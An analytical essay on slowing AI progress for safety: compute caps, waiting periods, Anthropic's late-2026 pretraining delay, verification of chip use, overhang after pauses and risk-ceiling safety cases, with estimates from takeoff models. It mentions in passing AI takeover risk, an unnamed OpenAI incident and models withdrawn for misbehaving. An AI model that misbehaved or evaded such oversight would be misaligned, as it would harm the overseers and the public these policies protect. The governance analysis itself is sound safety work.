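A cap on the share of a company's chips used for capabilities research allows more of that research as the company adds chips. ronbodkin assumes that computing power increases by about 180% a year. At that rate, a company that kept to the 15% cap would have as many chips for capabilities research after 17 months as it had before the cap. It would still be well behind a company without a cap, but a government that wanted to hold the pace down would have to keep lowering the limit.

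The AI Futures Project suggested a stricter version in August 2026. Companies would use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capabilities. They might pass off capabilities research as safety research, and a regulator would often find it hard to tell the two apart. The project therefore suggests making companies publish nearly all the code and results of their safety work. A company that hid capabilities research there would fund the research alone but share the benefits with its competitors. Rivalry would help to enforce this rule, so ending the rivalry could weaken it.

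### Waiting periods

Amodei proposes a waiting period for frontier models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it. He calls it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

Both Gould and Bostock and Lifland used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate how much time such a rule would gain. Gould and Bostock looked at the arrival of superintelligence, and Lifland looked at two earlier milestones:

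| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the 60–90 day wait, he assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. For the 14-day wait, he assumes the company keeps to it throughout takeoff.

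The delays are modest because research doesn't stop during the wait. It carries on with the best model that has already completed its own wait, and that model is only slightly worse. Still, the final delay can be longer than the wait itself, because slower research means that each later model also arrives later. If the speed of research depends only on the AI doing it, and the wait is fairly short, a rough rule is

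delay ≈ wait × ln(pace at the end / pace at the start)

If the pace of progress rises tenfold over the period, the delay is the wait multiplied by ln 10, or about 2.3. A 60-day wait then causes a delay of about 138 days and a 14-day wait causes one of about 32 days, both close to what Gould and Bostock found. The delay to full automation of AI research is shorter because the pace has risen less by then.

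If there is no acceleration, the logarithm is zero and nothing is lost by waiting. The AI Futures Project makes the same point about a rule that would let companies use only models trained at least nine months earlier. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could accept the rule, because they would expect it to have little effect.

Amodei hoped that pacing would gain a year or two. By the rough rule, a year's delay would require waiting more than five months, even with a tenfold acceleration. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain the time he wants.

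Waiting periods also provide practice time directly. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a system in which a developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. The developer could then use that version of the model only for safety testing for a set number of days, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, for instance if a patched model could stop a harmful one.

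A developer might try to avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant. In annawang's version, the wait applies as soon as a model is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so small steps add up. The developer could keep training the model during the wait. Banning that training would give the developer a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and unused algorithmic improvements would accumulate.

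Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports waiting periods but wants the public to have the model for at least 90 days before its developer may use it to build a successor. Outside researchers could then practise on the best existing system, which they can't do now if its developer keeps it internal. The drawback is that competitors could train their own models on its outputs.

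### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day waiting period before each model that advances the frontier can be used in research on improving the capabilities of later models (quoted in Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The first full reports on the July incident at OpenAI took seven weeks, so 14 days would be enough for some tests but not for an investigation like that one, for which a 60-day wait would have been long enough.

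Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects from the teams that work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models.

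In Lifland's modelling, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company keeps looking for better algorithms during the six weeks, so the training run starts late but with better software, which makes up most of the lost time. A waiting period that applies throughout takeoff, like the 14-day wait, slows the research itself.

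The six weeks are still useful, even though the figure is small. Anthropic's safety staff can use that time to study current models and prepare for the next one, with more than 100 extra colleagues. If those colleagues would otherwise have improved capabilities, the move also takes human labour away from the feedback loop. But a company that does this still needs to be ready by almost the same date.

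Häggström calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if the loop needed six more generations of models to get out of control, and all progress stopped for 14 days each time, the world would gain only 84 days. Gould and Bostock found a gain of less than half that, because research continues during the wait in their model.

Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the 60–90 day wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. If that is right, competition directly affects the speed of Anthropic's loop, because the company would wait to use its newest models for research if its competitors did too. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic wants other companies to follow its example.

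### Verification and enforcement

Someone who accepts all of these estimates can still defend the original argument. The delays come from rules that companies have to obey, not from weaker pressure from rivals. If that pressure eased but no rules were imposed, the loop could run as fast as before.

That reply is correct, and it shows how much depends on enforcement. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on inputs requires auditors to know what all of a company's chips are doing. This obviously applies to a compute cap, but it also applies to a waiting period. Auditors would have to check that the company wasn't running the new model for research on its own computers, passing the work to a customer with access to the model, or using a rival's newest model instead. A company could break either kind of rule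 with chips the auditors didn't know about.

Larsen and Dean suggest that companies log every job that runs on their chips, sort the jobs into capabilities research and other uses, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the results. In supplements to the proposal, they concede that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6%.

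If this means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company with a 15% cap might actually use 21% for capabilities research. By the earlier rule of thumb, progress would then be about 2.4 times slower instead of 3.1, so cheating on that scale would weaken the cap but not make it useless.

Chips are at least easier to control than ideas. Carlsmith notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that frontier AI depends on a lot of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage. He still expects both domestic and international restraint to be difficult.

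Easing rivalry and enforcing limits may depend on each other. A company that distrusts its competitors won't accept a long wait, and it has little reason to trust them unless somebody can check what they do. Larsen and Dean expect that verified disclosures would let competitors believe a company that says it is slowing down. If so, verification would both reduce the motive to race and make a limit on the feedback loop enforceable. The original argument's premises treat the two as separate matters.

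The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown in the United States alone to gain about a year, but it thinks an agreement between countries could gain years and potentially decades. Countries could hide chips more easily than companies can, so the agreement would need stronger checks, such as devices that monitor the traffic between chips.

### A model without a software explosion

The estimates for waiting periods, the training delay and the tenfold cut all come from versions of the AI Futures Model, and the estimate for the 15% cap comes from the same group. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Different assumptions can change the estimates a lot, as the 20-month gap between ronbodkin's two scenarios shows. If takeoff is slower and progress accelerates less, a waiting period of the same length gains less.

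By contrast, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption, because progress in algorithms in its model depends on computing power for experiments and not on labour. The paper forecasts AI's time horizon, which is the time humans need for software tasks that AI has a 50% chance of completing. This time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

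Better algorithms get harder to find in this model, so they keep improving at a steady rate only if the number of chips for experiments keeps growing. After a short adjustment,

growth of algorithms = (λ/β) × growth of experiment compute

where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training compute and experiment compute grow together, the time horizon grows in proportion to both:

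growth of time horizon = c × growth of research compute

The constant c comes from past data. If the growth rate of computing power halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves as well.

In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, progress depends on how fast the stock of chips grows, and it would eventually stop if computing power stopped growing. If a company cut its stock to a tenth once and then increased it by 180% a year, its progress would end up about 27 months behind, the time it would take to rebuild the stock. In the AI Futures Model, progress can continue even with a fixed stock.

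Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Each family contains models of different sizes that use the same algorithms, so differences within a family should come mainly from computing power. As the theory predicts, the time horizon rose at a similar rate with computing power in both families. They don't consider the result decisive because it covers only two families and the gains seemed to level off somewhat in the largest models.

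They also used OpenAI's projections, in which its spending on computing power grows more slowly toward 2030. Under these projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time is delayed by seven years. These delays are far longer than those from a waiting period because slower growth in computing power goes on for years, and the model includes nothing to offset it.

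The model fits 2026 less well. The tenfold yearly growth in time horizons that METR reported early that year means doubling every 3.6 months. The model fits this only if computing power also began growing nearly twice as fast. At Anthropic, growth in training compute did not accelerate enough to explain the speed-up, though growth in research chips may have. Whitfill and colleagues say their model applies only until a software explosion begins. They also sketch a version that includes labour, in which a slowdown in chips has less effect if labour keeps growing at its old rate.

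Which limits are worth having depends on how AI progress is modelled. In the main version of the time-horizon model, a waiting period would not slow progress, because AI labour is not an input to research. Limiting the growth of computing power would slow all progress. Ending rivalry would too, if it made companies buy fewer chips. If the feedback loop is strong, the waiting period gains more time, while software keeps improving on the chips companies already have even if growth in chips slows.

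A government that doesn't know which model is closer to the truth could use both kinds of limit. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would also combine the two if politics allowed, but their reason is that a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has longer-term benefits. They judge caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and if one were much easier to adopt, they would push for that one.

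## At which capability levels a slowdown adds time

A slowdown helps practice only if it adds time at capability levels worth studying. Compute caps and waiting periods add time at different levels, so the total delay is a poor measure of how much practice a slowdown allows.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frontier would pass through four successive capability bands in 8, 4, 2 and 1 months. Different slowdowns would change the length of each band, in months, as follows:

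| | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Half the pace everywhere | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| Half the pace from band 3 on | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| A two-month wait in every band | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 8 |

Halving the pace in every band adds 15 months, but 8 of them fall in band 1 and only 1 in band 4. A two-month wait in every band adds only 8 months in total, but it triples the time in band 4, from one month to three.

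Which slowdown is better depends on how much more valuable practice becomes at higher levels. If a month of practice is equally valuable in every band, halving the pace gives researchers almost twice as much value as the waits do. If a month is worth twice as much in each band as in the one below, halving the pace is worth as much as 32 extra months in band 1, and the waits are worth 30. The waits also cause only about half the delay, which matters to a country that has only a year or so before a rival catches up. If a month is worth three times as much in each band as in the one below, the waits are worth more than halving the pace, at 80 months compared with 65.

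In this example, the frontier does not advance during each wait. Under Amodei's proposal, research would continue, so each wait would add less than its full length to each band. Much of the added time would still come late. By Lifland's estimates, a 60–90 day wait would add roughly 1.5–3 months between full automation of AI research and automation of nearly all white-collar work.

### Compute shares and older models

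The AI Futures Project expects the same pattern from its own proposals. If companies may use only a constant share of their computing power for capabilities research, the slowdown would add time mostly at relatively low capability levels. If they may use only models at least nine months old for that research, progress would be faster than under the compute limit at low capability levels and slower at high ones.

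The age rule becomes stricter as progress speeds up. When the frontier advances by 14 index points a year, a nine-month-old model is 10.5 points behind it. At 28 points a year, it is 21 points behind.

A model of takeoff by Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes it possible to put numbers on the effect of a constant share. Its formula for the pace of progress is

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

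F is capability, which runs from 0 (AI that can fully automate coding) to 1 (AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything). K is the company's total computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capabilities research. φ(F) is the productivity of research with AI at level F, and it rises tenfold over the takeoff. Gan sets the full-speed takeoff at 18 months, following an example from the AI Futures Project. Solving the formula for different policies gives these times:

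| | Whole takeoff | Upper half of the capability range |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18 months | 2.9 months |
| A quarter of the usual research share throughout | 26.6 | 3.6 |
| A one-year pause at the start, then the usual share | 23.2 | 2.1 |
| A one-year pause at the start, then a quarter of the usual share | 30 | 2.9 |

Cutting the research share to a quarter halves the pace at first and adds 8.6 months in total, but less than one of those months falls in the upper half of the range. The company reaches the upper half about 8 months late, and by then it has 2.5 times as many chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same model, notes more generally that a company that slows down or pauses reaches each later level with more computing power. A constant share therefore adds the least time at the last levels, unless the slowdown also leads companies to buy fewer chips.

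### Whether late time is worth more

The AI Futures Project wants the extra time late in takeoff because going too fast is more dangerous then and the AI systems available can do more to help with alignment and governance. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that people will know more by then about what powerful models are like, and will perhaps have better political opportunities. Amodei also wants to slow down at what he calls "this most treacherous stretch of the journey", though he rejects a pause.

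Spending time near dangerous levels also adds risk. Gan separates the danger of having a model in use, which grows with every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends only on how much stronger it is. Slowing down adds to the danger from use. In Gan's scenario, a one-month pause carries about a 0.2% chance of catastrophe at the start of takeoff and more than 40% at the end. These figures depend on the assumption that half of the danger comes from models in use. If that is roughly right, the best levels for practice are somewhat below the most dangerous ones. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* similarly argues that a company that stays near a dangerous level gives thieves more time to steal a nearly dangerous model.

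Early practice can also be very valuable if its lessons last. Gan assumes that safety knowledge protects every later model. Under this assumption, a year of ordinary safety research at the start of takeoff reduces all later danger by 64%, while the wait itself adds less than 2 percentage points of risk. The 64% isn't independent evidence, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's guess about what regulation could achieve. But the result does show that the preference for a late slowdown depends on how well lessons carry over. Early months are safe and require little sacrifice if lessons carry over well, but researchers also need time at the later levels if each level brings new kinds of failure, as the July incident at OpenAI did.

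### When to start

The AI Futures Project would still start a slowdown early. In August 2026, it was confident that an aggressive slowdown should start by the time companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median dates for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some members thought starting an aggressive slowdown immediately would clearly be good, and others thought it would be neutral or slightly good. All of them wanted a moderate trial slowdown right away.

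Their reasons are mostly practical and political. A government that plans to wait may change its mind, or may still be arguing about whether AI has reached the milestone when it passes a more dangerous one. In the four-band example, bands 3 and 4 together last three months, so a government that took three months to act after band 3 began would slow neither. An early start also sets a precedent and gives officials and auditors experience. Larsen and Dean doubt that the year gained by their compute cap is enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to set up a more durable policy.

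Starting a slowdown early mainly adds time before AI can automate coding. It could also use up some of the American lead over China, unless better security against theft made up for the loss.

By December, Lifland had gone further and wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that a promise to stop later is hard to believe, whereas a company that slows down now makes a visible sacrifice. Neither argument depends on current models being the best ones to study.

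The case against a short early pause is stronger than the case against starting a long slowdown early. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause that ends before the most useful capability levels only postpones them. Such a pause also keeps researchers from finding out where those levels are. A slowdown that starts early and continues through the useful levels avoids both problems.

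### What accumulates during a pause

A pause could reduce the time available to practice on later systems. Chips and ideas may accumulate while developers hold back, and this overhang could then let them move through the next capability levels faster or skip them.

Suppose developers in the four-band example pause for six months at the end of band 1. If progress then resumes at its old rate, the remaining bands still last 4, 2 and 1 months. If developers instead catch up at once to where they would have been without the pause, the frontier jumps to the start of band 4. In that case, researchers gain six months with systems at the top of band 1 but get no practice with systems in bands 2 and 3.

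According to AI Impacts, a restriction on training causes rapid progress later only if companies evade it or it ends suddenly, and if progress can then catch up most of the way to where it would have been. A restriction could end suddenly because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a foreign breakthrough alarms the government. A stable restriction that is hard to evade would not cause rapid progress later, however fast companies could advance without it.

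A company that pauses is unlikely to catch up fully. Developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one, and a paused company misses that experience. It also misses the revenue, investment, staff and data that better models would have brought, and the help those models would have given with research. AI Impacts expects partial catch-up but doesn't know how much.

A company that only partly catches up after a pause can still lose practice time. In Gan's model, chips accumulate during a pause but ideas don't. If a company pauses for a year and then returns to its usual research share, it passes through the upper half of the range in 2.1 months instead of 2.9, and takeoff ends only about 5 months later than it would have without the pause. If the company instead uses a quarter of its usual share after the pause, it takes the full 2.9 months and can use the freed chips for safety.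 The accumulated chips therefore shorten practice only if companies use them for capabilities.

### The argument of 2023 and its replies

Overhang was one of the main objections to a pause in 2023, after an open letter called for six months without training any model stronger than GPT-4. Opponents pointed out that the performance per dollar of AI chips was doubling every 2.5 years, so the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. They doubted that governments would lift a pause gradually, since rivals outside it would be catching up. They also expected alignment research to stagnate if researchers could study only GPT-4 and weaker models. They thought it had stagnated before 2020, when most of the work was theoretical.

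The models available in 2026 are much more useful to study than GPT-4, so researchers would lose less from a pause now. However, chips also accumulate faster now because companies spend much more on them. If computing power grows by 180% a year, as ronbodkin assumes, a 16-fold increase takes less than three years. A long slowdown would probably reduce that growth. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests that slower progress would weaken demand for chips, and that manufacturers who sold fewer chips would also improve them more slowly. A six-month pause would be too short for this to help much.

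In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that racing ahead does not avoid the danger. They think intelligence probably has thresholds, and that an AI that needs a large share of the world's chips might soon discover algorithms that let thousands of smarter AIs run on those same chips. Alternatively, if training takes far more computing power than running the finished model, the training chips can run many copies as soon as training ends. Either way, developers can produce a sudden jump without having paused.

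They also deny that building AI sooner solves the alignment problem, since nobody is close to knowing how to make AI care about what its designers want. This is their usual doubt about practice, and only people who already share it will be persuaded. Their point about thresholds is more widely useful, because smooth growth in chips doesn't guarantee smooth growth in capabilities. They add that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. That is a good reason to distrust his use of the argument, but it doesn't show the argument is wrong.

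Supporters of a pause can also answer that it should end only when developers know how to proceed safely, so faster progress afterwards would matter less. This is a fair defense of an ideal pause, but real governments may end one early. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a "blunder" to halt progress and resume later in a worse position. He finds pacing more promising because it could slow progress without interrupting it.

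### If progress comes mainly from software

When software drives progress, the overhang depends on which activities the slowdown restricts. A ban on large training runs leaves developers free to look for better algorithms and then use those algorithms in the next run. Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining is a mild case of this, because continued research would make up most of the lost time. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* estimates that final training runs use about a tenth of research computing, and therefore recommends limiting all research computing.

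Ideas would still accumulate during a slowdown, but more slowly. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The computing power needed for the more demanding improvements doubled each year, but Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The AI Futures Project expects that even during a complete pause in training, people would find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and companies might stockpile training data.

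Idle chips become more dangerous once AI does the research, because they can then run researchers as well as experiments. Suppose a company quadruples its chips during a pause. By Tadepalli's formula, if people do the research and their number stays the same, progress afterwards is about 1.9 times as fast. If AI does the research and the number of AI researchers also quadruples, progress is 4 times as fast, and a capability band that would have taken a month takes about a week. The speed-up would be smaller if many of the new AI researchers duplicated one another's work.

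The AI Futures Project calls such stockpiles "dry tinder". It worries about them most under an international agreement, which could last for years and then collapse. Its plan for such an agreement therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction". It considers this less important for a slowdown in one country, which would be shorter.

A pause also interrupts more when the feedback loop is strong, because developers who hold back don't build the better AI that would have done the next round of research. They can't fully catch up just by switching their chips back on, but once they restart, they have more chips to run the loop on. So ending the restrictions gradually matters more in this case than when people do the research. AI Impacts recommends either a slowly rising ceiling or audits of each training run, rather than a cap that simply expires.

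### Limits tied to evidence of safety

A government could also base its limits on danger instead of dates. A developer could proceed only if outside assessors accepted its safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a model won't cause serious harm. In a version the AI Futures Project proposed in August, assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company's whole operation, and the company would have to keep that risk below a limit such as 1% a month. The project admitted this was enormously high compared with the limits for aircraft, but thought even 1% might be hard to achieve during an intelligence explosion.

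Such a limit can put nearly all of the delay at high capability levels. Gan models a ceiling of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. A full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and stays below that ceiling until month 13, when capability is a little over a third of the way through its range. The ceiling then slows progress enough to delay the end of takeoff by a year. Unlike a constant compute share, the ceiling adds no time at the lowest levels.

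It also gives companies more ways to comply. A company could switch to a safer but less efficient design, pay for more monitoring, or withdraw a model that misbehaves. If it has strong evidence that a more capable model is safe, it can move ahead and use that model for safety research.

The length of the delay depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody knows. In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the risk ceiling allows if no safety research were done. Getting below the ceiling takes at least 17 months, even if every chip goes to safety research. If that research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can both stay below the ceiling and finish within the 30 months Gan allows before a rival could overtake.

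Westover thinks safety cases are the wrong way to slow down now. He compares them to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may work less well than expected. Häggström uses a similar image, but his driver is in thick fog and can't see the edge, so Häggström wants the car to stop. Westover adds that blocking dangerous models would not protect against thieves who steal the methods for making them. A pause that began only when assessors found danger might also come too suddenly for countries to coordinate.

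His other main objection is that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Assessors would have to rely on contested judgements while companies pressed them to approve. He argues that companies would probably carry on as before, but with official approval. Assessors could also hold companies back for so long that an adversary overtook them.

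In its August proposal, the AI Futures Project had listed many of these weaknesses, including pressure on assessors and the risk of favouritism, but still called the risk limit its best guess at an ideal system. In an essay the project published three months later, Westover argues for simpler limits while people develop a proper science of risk assessment. One such limit would bar companies from using models less than six months old for AI research. This change of emphasis makes sense if danger is close, because a system that needs years to mature won't be ready for the next few bands.

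Still others want the pace of AI development to depend on evidence. IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposed in August that the government identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move people and chips into safety work or into making existing AI more widely useful. People who doubt that AI will improve rapidly could accept such thresholds, as they could waiting periods.

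Anthropic delayed training its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" first. He also expected training to start in January. Without a published test for the standard, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would wait longer if it hadn't met the standard by then.

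*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests a way to combine the two approaches. Companies would start under a fixed cap on research computing, and a company could get a higher cap if assessors approved its safety case. If the assessors couldn't reach a judgement, the cap would stay where it was, so a slow or inconclusive assessment would add practice time instead of removing it. Assessors who gave in to pressure could still raise the cap too soon.
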